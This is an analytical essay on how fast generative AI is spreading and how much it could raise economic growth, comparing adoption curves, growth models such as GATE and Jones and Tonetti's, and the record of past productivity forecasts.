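The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made the best-known comparison between the early adoption of AI and that of earlier technologies. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the pace of AI, they found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for the personal computer. Anthropic cites the same research as showing that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rates that AI reached in two.

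These comparisons count AI's spread from the release of ChatGPT. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang count from February 2019 and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that they treat as the first usable product. They count the personal computer from 1977, with the Apple II and its rivals, and the internet from 1995, when it opened to commercial use. Measured this way, AI has spread about as fast as the internet. In the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45% of employed adults were using generative AI for their jobs, and the internet had reached 42% after six years.

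The table shows how long each technology took to reach about the same share of workers from different starting points.

| Use at work | From the breakthrough | From the first usable product | From the mass-market standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, 46% in 1993 | 22 years (microprocessor, 1971) | 16 years (Apple II and rivals, 1977) | 12 years (IBM PC, 1981) |
| Internet, 42% in 2001 | – | 6 years (commercial opening, 1995) | – |
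| Generative AI, 45% in 2026 | 13 to 14 years (AlexNet, 2012) | 7 years (GPT-2, 2019) | 3 to 4 years (ChatGPT, 2022) |

AI spread faster than the personal computer from every starting point. Whether it has spread faster than the internet depends on the starting dates, because Esposito and Zhang move AI's back by almost four years but leave the internet's at 1995. That seems hard to justify. Very few people could have used GPT-2 for any part of their job, and Epoch AI considers it unreasonable to start with models from before about 2020 because they were so much less useful. The internet also existed as a research network for decades before 1995. Starting in 1969, with its predecessor ARPANET, would give 32 years.

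The choice of start date matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because measuring how fast adoption is rising now doesn't require one. Use of generative AI at work rose from 33% to 45% between mid-2024 and the second quarter of 2026, or about six points a year. Internet use at work rose by about six and a half points a year between 1997 and 2001, then stopped rising for at least two years.

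Narayanan and Kapoor object to measuring adoption by counting users. *Lab vs. Life* quotes them as saying that the 40% of adults who used generative AI in August 2024 used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, and that by some measures AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer. They also object that comparing AI with the personal computer ignores how expensive computers were. Their point about hours is good, but showing that AI was slower would require similar figures for early computers. Their point about price is weaker, because a low price is one reason a technology spreads quickly, and a forecaster should count it.

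### The argument that organisations set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, is the best-known case for expecting AI to follow the pace of earlier technologies. They predict that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity and the internet. Some of the premises behind their conclusion are stronger than others.

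They first claim that tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. AI agents' low success rates on real freelance projects support this claim. But the best agent's rate rose from 2.5% to about 16% in less than a year, so the gap between test scores and performance at work may not last for decades.

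They also argue that developers can't close that gap in the laboratory. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to test each version on real roads to learn what to fix. Much of what a company knows is also secret or unwritten, so a model can't learn it from text. If most work is more like driving than chess, each round of improvement has to wait for people to use the previous one. *Lab vs. Life* replies that programming may be closer to chess, and that an AI trained to excel at it might pick up general skills that let it learn other work with less feedback.

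Narayanan and Kapoor say adoption is slow because people need time to learn new tools and mistakes can be dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they cite a survey in which most American doctors used AI, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

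The most important premise is that organisations have to change before they benefit, and that better models don't make them change any faster. Factories, for example, had to reorganise around electric motors. Some institutions hardly change at all. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the mid-twentieth century, even though the drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it up, because earlier software had already made those parts fast. In law, they expect opposing sides to use AI to create more work for each other, with little benefit to society.

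Narayanan's slides give radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. Hinton's forecast is a good example of wrongly inferring employment from capability, but one heavily regulated profession is too little evidence to show how fast others will change.

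Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. They say it counts only curious early users, and that growth had already slowed a year later, when ChatGPT had just 200 million. They are right that two months of sign-ups can't show whether companies are reorganising. But the slowdown didn't last. According to figures Epoch AI collected, ChatGPT went from 110 million users in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025. An S-curve fitted to the first year would have set the ceiling far too low, which is the mistake Van den Bulte and Lilien describe.

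### Why AI might spread faster than electricity did

Anthropic argues that AI has spread faster than earlier technologies because it runs on devices and networks that people already have, and because they can use it by typing or speaking. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after it reached cities, and the personal computer took about 20 years to reach most American homes. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this argument, but they think that removing the need for new infrastructure has made diffusion only slightly faster. Anthropic's own research partly supports them. It found that companies need to give a model the right information before it can do complex work, and that some will first have to make expensive changes to their data and organisation.

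AI also improves after people have adopted it, and the improvements can reach them almost immediately, whereas a factory that wanted a better motor had to buy and install one. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models, moves to the newest model within two months. Most people don't benefit this quickly, because only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying for it in April 2025 and the free models were usually worse.

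Improvements in AI seem to change how people use it. From around the start of 2025 to August of that year, the share of Claude conversations in which the user handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. Anthropic can't say how much of this rise came from better models and how much from users gaining experience and confidence. The difference matters for forecasting because experience takes time to build, whereas a better model can reach every user at once.

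The most radical reply is that AI could speed up its own spread. In the past, companies relied on skilled workers to figure out how to use a new technology. Anthropic credits the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might take over this role. *Lab vs. Life* similarly suggests that AI could adapt to existing jobs, whereas employers had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies.

If better models help organisations change, that would undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's main premise. There was little sign of this when they wrote their guide in September 2025. OpenAI was then sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use AI. AI also can't issue licences or change liability law, though it might reduce the paperwork involved.

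However, slow organisations may not hold back a whole industry. *Lab vs. Life* points out that startups, or firms in countries with few rules, could adopt AI quickly and take customers from cautious rivals, as Uber did to taxi companies. Paul David described the same mechanism for older technologies: a new method takes over an industry without any existing firm switching to it. This happens faster when customers can easily change suppliers, so it is more likely in software than in hospitals.

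Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is hard to score because they don't name a measure. When people ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will be much like 2025. According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This test has a deadline, but people could still disagree about whether a particular assistant qualifies.

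The share of work hours in which people use AI would be a better test, since both sides agree that counting users isn't enough. That share was at most 3.5% in August 2024. If it passed a quarter by 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will take decades to spread would be difficult to defend. If it were still below a tenth by then, even with most firms using AI, they would have good evidence that organisations determine how fast AI spreads.

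## Growth models with automated labour and research

Adoption curves can help forecast when firms will use AI, but not how much it will raise economic output. Growth models represent output directly, and in some of them machines eventually do all the work, including research. Their forecasts range from growth of 2.5% a year in 2075 to output that becomes infinite before 2060. The differences depend mainly on how quickly machines take over work and how much the remaining human work limits output.

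### From more machines to explosive growth

In the simplest growth model, people work with machines:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, and A is technology. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. If firms double their capital while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because each machine has fewer people to run it. Investing more therefore brings a one-off gain. Eventually all the investment goes into replacing machines that wear out, and only better technology can keep output per person growing.

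*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can take over every task below a threshold. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) A single rise in the threshold gives the economy another one-off gain, while a continuing rise keeps output growing. In the paper's scenario based on the past century, machines become able to do 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows by about 2% a year. With the other inputs unchanged, automating 5% of the remaining tasks each year would eventually produce growth of about 10% a year.

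Something different happens once machines can do every task. Firms can use this year's output to build more machines, but they can't build more people. When machines no longer need people, that limit disappears, and doubling the machines doubles output:

Y = A × K

Growth is then permanently faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating. The growth rate is A times the share of output that people invest, minus the rate at which machines wear out.

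Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that for most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to a larger population, which could produce more goods and ideas, and growth in the world economy sped up. This link broke when people in richer countries began having smaller families, but AI workers could restore it.

Growth becomes explosive when machines also do enough of the research that improves A. Higher output then pays for more machines, which make more discoveries, which make every machine more productive. Korinek and Suh show that this feedback produces an explosion if

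R > (1 − P) × (1 − θ)

R is the share of research tasks that machines do, and P is the share of production tasks. θ is above zero if past discoveries make new ones easier, and below zero if they make them harder. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses −2 in a similar equation, based on evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. With that value, if research and production were equally automated, machines would have to do more than three-quarters of each to cause an explosion. If machines did only a third of production, even fully automated research wouldn't cause one, because the right-hand side would be 2 and R can't be more than 1.

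In the model, output then becomes infinite at a definite date. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones called this a type II singularity in a paper first circulated in 2017. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result only shows that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. Davidson and Epoch AI use "explosive" more loosely, to mean growth in world output of more than 30% a year.

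### The weak-link calculation

Korinek and Suh's condition for an explosion assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a large amount of one task can make up fairly well for a shortage of another. Aghion and his co-authors had already warned that bottlenecks could limit the gains from automation.

Suppose output depends on two equally weighted tasks. AI makes one of them 1,000 times more productive, and the amount of the other stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

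1 / (½ × 1/1,000 + ½ × 1) = 1.998

times its old level, so it barely doubles. With an elasticity of 1, it rises by the square root of 1,000, or about 32-fold. The table repeats the calculation for the elasticities in three well-known models.

| Elasticity | Where modellers use it | New output, as a multiple of old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Korinek and Suh's condition for an explosion | 32 |
| 0.61 | Epoch AI's GATE, default setting | 2.9 |
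| 0.5 | Korinek and Suh's main scenarios | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 1.3 |

Making the first task a million times more productive, instead of a thousand, would raise the top figure to 1,000 and hardly change the others. Moving people to the slow task would help more. If workers started evenly split between the two tasks and could switch freely, output with an elasticity of 0.5 would rise almost fourfold.

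Computers are the main historical evidence for weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as observing that an ordinary desktop now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. The US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The history of computers is good evidence that speeding up some tasks enormously hasn't been enough to accelerate growth, but it can't show what happens when few human tasks are left.

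Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to AI. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, making software infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2%. They take all the cognitive work that people do to be a third of GDP. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

That last result holds everything else constant, so the people whose work AI takes over do none of the remaining work. If they all moved to the remaining work and were just as productive there, the same formula would give a gain of nearly half, even with no new machines. Weak links still prevent an explosion, but the first figure is too low for an economy in which people can change jobs.

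### Assuming a date for full automation

Korinek and Suh take the date of full automation as an input. They simulate full automation in 5 years and in 20 years, because Geoffrey Hinton said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In both cases growth eventually settles at 18% a year, so output doubles about every four years.

The 18% is often quoted as the result of automating everything within 20 years, but the date only determines when the economy reaches that rate. The rate itself comes from four other inputs. With every task automated, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and 10% of capital wears out. People discount the future by 4% a year, and a parameter for how strongly they prefer steady consumption is set at 2. The growth rate is

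(0.5 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18

If each unit of capital produced 0.3 units a year and nothing else changed, growth would be 8%.

To keep growing at 18%, people would have to invest 56% of output. If they invested only 20%, the rate Jones and Tonetti use, new machines would only just replace old ones and the economy wouldn't grow. The model's forecast therefore depends as much on saving as on technology. The 18% also assumes no improvement in A. When Korinek and Suh add automated research in a separate simulation, output becomes infinite shortly after year ten.

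Wages depend on whether firms automate faster than they build machines. With little automation, extra machines make workers scarcer and raise their pay. In both AGI scenarios, wages collapse before full automation, to the level that a machine would earn. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, notes that wages can also fall if automation is fast but never complete. In one such simulation, wages start recovering after about nine years, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

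Korinek and Suh's model has no separate adoption stage. Firms use a machine as soon as it can do the task and is no more expensive than a person. They also face no extra cost for building machines quickly, so only people's willingness to save limits investment.

### Deriving the date from computing power

In Epoch AI's GATE, the date of full automation depends heavily on the computation needed to train an AI that can do everything. The default is 10^36.5 operations, based on a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra. The largest training run at the start of 2025 had used about 5 × 10^25, so computation has to increase about 60-billion-fold. Better algorithms and letting models reason for longer both count towards this increase. Epoch AI assumes automation starts to rise at around 10^30.5 operations, after which every tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks.

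A single planner, who by default knows how automation will unfold, decides how much of the world's output to spend on consumption, chips, research into chips and software, and ordinary capital. Greater automation raises output, which pays for more computing power. *GATE* explains that this gradually turns labour into something that investment can increase. The model includes research on chips and AI software, but not on other fields such as medicine or materials.

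In the model, growth accelerates long before full automation. Potlogea and Ho report that it can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when AI can do about 50 to 70%. On the default settings, growth reaches about 30% by 2035. Ege Erdil expects this to take longer and, in remarks quoted by Cunningham, warns that the model itself may be wrong.

GATE includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. These rise steeply for chips, because a new chip factory typically takes about two years to start production, and less steeply for other capital. But the model assumes no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and firms using it. If firms took five years to adopt each new capability, growth of 30% would probably be delayed by more than five years, because slower growth would also leave less money for chips.

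The least believable part of the default run is its first year, when the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI, roughly 125 times what Epoch AI estimates major AI firms spent in 2024. Investment came nowhere near that in 2025, so the model's dates were already too early. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap, including uncertainty about what AI will be able to do and companies' inability to capture all the benefits of their research, but they can't say which matters most.

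They also tested more cautious assumptions by cutting the returns to AI research, having investors expect a 50% chance that no more than 30% of tasks could ever be automated, and stopping workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. This is good evidence that GATE's acceleration doesn't depend on investors with perfect foresight or on workers who can change jobs instantly. It is weaker evidence about the real economy, because firms in the model still adopt AI immediately and first-year investment is still many times too high.

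### Extending the past pace of automation

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on the history of automation since 1950. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks that have long been essential to an industry and estimate how much of each was automated at different dates. By their estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in the US private business sector in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

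They conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Automation raises growth mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the sector's TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower.

The 81% is not comparable with the shares of tasks in GATE, because Jones and Tonetti's list includes tasks that machines took over decades ago, while automation in GATE starts from the work that people do now. If the figures were comparable, the US economy should already be growing explosively.

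In these forecasts, machines also help produce ideas, and new ideas improve the machines. One version projects forward the historical trends of the whole business sector. In that version, annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. Whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people forever makes little difference over the next 75 years.

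In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people has grown by 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The simulation places the break with the past in 2020, six years ago, with growth already at 4.2%. A later start would push these dates back.

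The two versions differ mainly in how much further growth each 1% of growth in total output eventually produces through extra machines and research. The figure is 0.95% in the business-sector version and 2.06% in the computer version. Growth settles at a constant rate if this figure is below 1% and explodes if it is above 1%.

Because 0.95 is close to 1, even the cautious version would eventually reach growth of 19% a year, though only after a very long time. If the elasticity is 0.5, the value Korinek and Suh use, and the other inputs stay the same, Jones and Tonetti's approximation gives about 1.3 instead of 0.95. Slow acceleration would then become an eventual explosion, but from today's growth rate it would still be more than a century away. The forecast of slow growth over the next few decades is therefore much more robust than the long-run forecast.

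The historical data are a larger weakness, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call their measurement heroic. If firms automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum lead in the business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Automation might then explain little of past growth, and that history would be much weaker evidence for future acceleration.

The paper is also still changing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised a February version in which automation accounted for about half of past growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes another version, in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and could explode after 2100.

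The table compares how the models set their speed.

| Model | What determines the speed of automation | Adjustment costs | Adoption delays | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | An assumed date, 5 or 20 years away | No | No | 18% a year after full automation |
| GATE | Investment in computing power | Yes, for chips and other capital | No | About 30% a year by 2035 |
| Jones and Tonetti, business sector | Automation since 1950 | No | Only those in the historical data | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
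| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Automation in that industry since 1987 | No | Only those in the historical data | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |

The firms in Jones and Tonetti's model also switch to machines as soon as doing so is profitable. But ChatGPT had to account for how many businesses had actually automated each task, so slow adoption in the past lowers the rate that Jones and Tonetti project. This helps their forecast if AI spreads like earlier machines, but makes it less accurate if AI spreads much faster.

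Bayesian Investor makes this criticism in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because they think automation will happen sooner than even Jones and Tonetti's fast version allows. Both GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model include weak links, so the choice of elasticity can't by itself explain why GATE gives 30% by 2035 and Jones and Tonetti's model gives 2.5% by 2075. Most of the disagreement is about how fast machines will take over the remaining human tasks.

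### Physical limits, regulation and demand

A common objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that software can't lay bricks or look after patients. When Epoch AI launched *GATE*, it acknowledged that the model lets AI replace people in every task, although many tasks would require robots. If robots improve slowly, physical work limits output. Jones and Tonetti's result for cognitive work suggests that output could then rise substantially without explosive growth.

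Natural resources are another possible limit. Korinek and Suh added a fixed supply of minerals that earns a tenth of all income to their model. Growth then eventually stops, and wages fall to the level of machines' earnings even though some tasks always need people. But the limit may be far away. By Epoch AI's estimates, waste heat would cap computing at about 2 × 10^38 operations a year, some 20 billion times what was available for running AI in 2025.

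Limits on training could matter sooner. Research cited in the GATE paper suggests that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs once they reach somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. Reaching the equivalent of 10^36.5 operations would then depend heavily on better algorithms and longer reasoning.

Governments could also require people to keep doing certain jobs. Korinek and Suh give judge, lawmaker and priest as examples of jobs that society may not want machines to do. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages rising even after full automation becomes possible. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

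But growth can be very fast for years before the last few human tasks limit it. For a forecast of the next 20 years, rules that slow adoption across large industries would matter more than a permanent ban on robot judges. AI Frontiers gives the example of health care, where hospitals need regulatory approval, insurance cover and clear liability before they can rely on a diagnostic system. Those who expect faster growth reply that large profits would give investors and firms a strong reason to remove such obstacles. Neither GATE nor Korinek and Suh's model includes this delay, so they can't be used to judge who is right about timing.

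Demand is another problem, because if wages collapse, it isn't obvious who will buy the extra output. The problem can't arise in Korinek and Suh's model or in GATE, because a single typical household both does the work and owns the machines, and it buys whatever it doesn't invest. In a real economy, most of the income would go to the people who own machines, and they could spend it on more machines. That would solve the problem in principle, but growth of 18% would still require people to keep investing more than half of a rapidly growing income.

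Spending could also shift towards work that machines can't do, such as nursing and teaching, which would hold down average growth, as it does in the OECD's forecast. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Potlogea and Ho think sceptics overrate it, because much stricter bottlenecks usually didn't prevent rapid growth in GATE. But GATE models consumer demand very simply, so it can't fully test the objection.

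### Signs of an approaching explosion

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus proposes looking for early signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He argues that the main question is how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, in which technology makes capital 10% more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. At that elasticity, neither input is a bottleneck. Growth accelerates even though innovation doesn't speed up, and a rising share of income goes to capital.

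Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear as a growth explosion approaches, and the data contradicted four of them. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary, productivity growth was slowing when it should have been speeding up. Nordhaus concluded that an explosion was unlikely before 2100.

There seems to be no full update of the six tests for 2026, but Jones and Tonetti's data allow a rough update of one. In that test, capital's share of US business income should approach 100%. The share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, and at that pace it would reach 100% in about 2170.

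Even so, the test could miss an explosion. In the central case of Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry version, capital's share of income stays at about 37% while growth accelerates without limit. Machines take over more tasks, but the tasks left to people become so valuable that workers keep their share. Nordhaus's tests therefore detect an explosion more reliably in an economy without weak links.

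A more direct sign would be AI speeding up research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March.

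Google DeepMind's evidence is more mixed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that the lab had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026).

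Weak links may explain why AI can do so much of the work without speeding up progress by as much. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If AI did 26% of a lab's work instantly and people still had to do the rest at their old pace, the lab would progress at most 1.35 times as fast. But the share of work that AI leads was rising very quickly in 2026, and at 90% the same calculation gives a speed-up of up to ten times.

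Some AI researchers think such a loop could make AI improve extremely fast on existing chips, before the wider economy changes much. Potlogea and Ho say GATE can't represent this, which is one reason it could be too conservative. But faster AI research would produce an economic explosion only if AI also sped up research and production in other fields. In May 2026 AI Frontiers reported no clear acceleration in US patents per researcher or in drug approvals, though both can lag discoveries by years.

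## Productivity delays and the record of economy-wide forecasts

In most growth models, firms benefit from a machine as soon as it can do a task. In the past, however, the benefits of major technologies have taken decades to appear in productivity statistics. Economists give two reasons. Firms need time to rebuild their operations around a new technology, and statisticians mostly don't count the rebuilding as output. If AI follows the same pattern, a few years of slow growth would be weak evidence against a later boom.

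### Electric motors and computers

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient, according to an article from History News Network. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* notes that electric lighting and motors reached 50% adoption only in the 1920s.

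Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove machines on several floors through a shaft and belts, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor, because owners could then build on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and David blamed the delay largely on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants".

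On this account, factory owners delayed because they were waiting for their old factories to wear out, not because they were slow to understand electricity. The delay for AI would then depend on how much firms have to scrap to benefit from it. A law firm can add a chatbot to its existing software without scrapping anything, but it may have to give up its hourly billing and its way of training junior lawyers before it gains much.

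The gains from electricity eventually came quickly. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of the 14 main groups of American manufacturing industries, and David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation and compare the United States with Britain. American workers had also become scarcer and more expensive after the First World War, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

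Computers seemed to repeat this history. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. From 1995 to 2004, US labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year, about twice as fast as before. The boom began about 25 years after Intel released its first microprocessor.

David suggested in 1990 that computers might raise productivity after a delay, as electricity had, and within five years they did. But his comparison gave no date for the productivity boom, and no one could have used it to predict that the boom would last only nine years. Economists still disagree about why it ended. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) describe one view, associated with the economist Robert Gordon, that installing computers across the economy raised productivity only once. Others think that good ideas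 remain but are getting harder to develop.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that part of the delay comes from how statisticians measure output. If a company pays staff to build an office, national accounts count the building as output. If it pays the same staff to redesign its work around AI, the accounts usually count their hours but not the redesign, as Syverson (2026) explains in an essay for the think tank EIG. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms reorganise and rises steeply afterwards, so its graph is shaped like a J.

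Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For three years, some of them redesign its operations instead, and the new methods start to raise output in the third year. The last column counts the redesign work as output, valued at the units those workers would otherwise have made.

| Year | Workers redesigning | Units per remaining worker | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
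|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.08 | 102.6 | 108 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.15 | 115 | 115 |

The company has 100 workers throughout, so output and labour productivity change by the same percentage. Measured productivity falls by 10% over two years, then rises by 28% over the next two. If the redesign is counted as output, productivity never falls, and the later rise is 15%.

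Measured total factor productivity has a second error. The company spent about 20 units' worth of work on the redesign, which is now capital. If the company needs a 10% return on that investment, about 2 of the 15 extra units in year 4 are that return. Statisticians who don't count the capital will attribute all 15 to better technology.

Measured growth for a whole economy is too low only while unmeasured spending is rising faster than output. If American firms increased their unmeasured spending on reorganisation from zero to 2% of output over four years, measured growth would be too low by about half a percentage point a year. If that spending then stayed at 2% of output, the error in the growth rate would disappear. A J-curve could easily hide a gain the size of Acemoglu's, but hiding several percentage points of growth a year would require a huge and highly visible reorganisation.

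Syverson and his co-authors found that, with earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade, with a total error of more than 10%. Syverson concludes that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI is having no effect. The warning is fair, but it makes a forecast based on the J-curve very hard to refute unless the forecaster also says when the dip will end.

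### Forecasts that missed the turns

US productivity growth has changed speed three times since the early 1990s, and professional forecasters, including the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), have mostly expected it to continue at its recent pace. CBO (2025) explains that its estimates of potential output depend mainly on the labour force, the capital stock and potential total factor productivity (TFP). A forecaster who uses such a model still has to decide whether TFP growth is about to speed up.

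After 1995, forecasters took several years to accept that growth had changed. Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams, then economists at the Federal Reserve, documented this delay. Most forecasters did not raise their long-run estimates until the boom was well under way.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake and predicted too much growth. In 2004 Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh, leading experts on how computers contribute to growth, projected that private-sector productivity would grow by 2.6% a year over the next decade. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, report average growth of 1.3% a year for 2005 to 2016, half the projected rate.

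They also report that the Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast of productivity growth from 1.8% a year in 2016 to 1.5% in 2017. Output per hour in the business sector has since grown by about 2.1% a year, so the cut made the forecast less accurate. When they compared past decades, they found that productivity growth in one decade is a very poor predictor of growth in the next.

The table scores two rules that require no expertise. One extends the recent trend, and the other always predicts 2.1%, the average since 1947.

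| Year of forecast | Recent trend | Later growth | Error from extending the trend | Error from predicting 2.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1.5% | Nearly 3% (1995–2004) | 1.5 points too low | 0.9 too low |
| 2004 | Nearly 3% | 1.5% (2007–19) | 1.5 points too high | 0.6 too high |
| 2019 | 1.5% | 2.2% (to autumn 2026) | 0.7 points too low | 0.1 too low |

The long-run average does better every time, but the comparison is biased in its favor. The average includes data up to 2026, which a forecaster in 1995 didn't have, and the comparison uses years in which extending the trend was bound to fail. A fair conclusion is that ten-year forecasts of US productivity have often been wrong by a percentage point or more. Most task-based forecasts of AI's effect are smaller than that error.

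### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

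Quarterly rates are volatile, and the bureau often revises them. The table gives earlier and revised figures for annualised growth in recent quarters.

| Quarter | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Third, 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First, 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Second, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third, 2026 | 3.6% | – |

The average revision was 0.7 points, ten times the annual effect that Acemoglu expects from AI, so a single quarter's figure is mostly noise as evidence about AI.

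Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that US private nonfarm business productivity would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought the slow growth of recent decades was more than a phase of the business cycle, although *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021) notes that he expected a small boost from the rapid move to digital work during the pandemic. He pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. Syverson's figure for the decade is about 1.5%, and the difference probably comes from later revisions and the choice of years.

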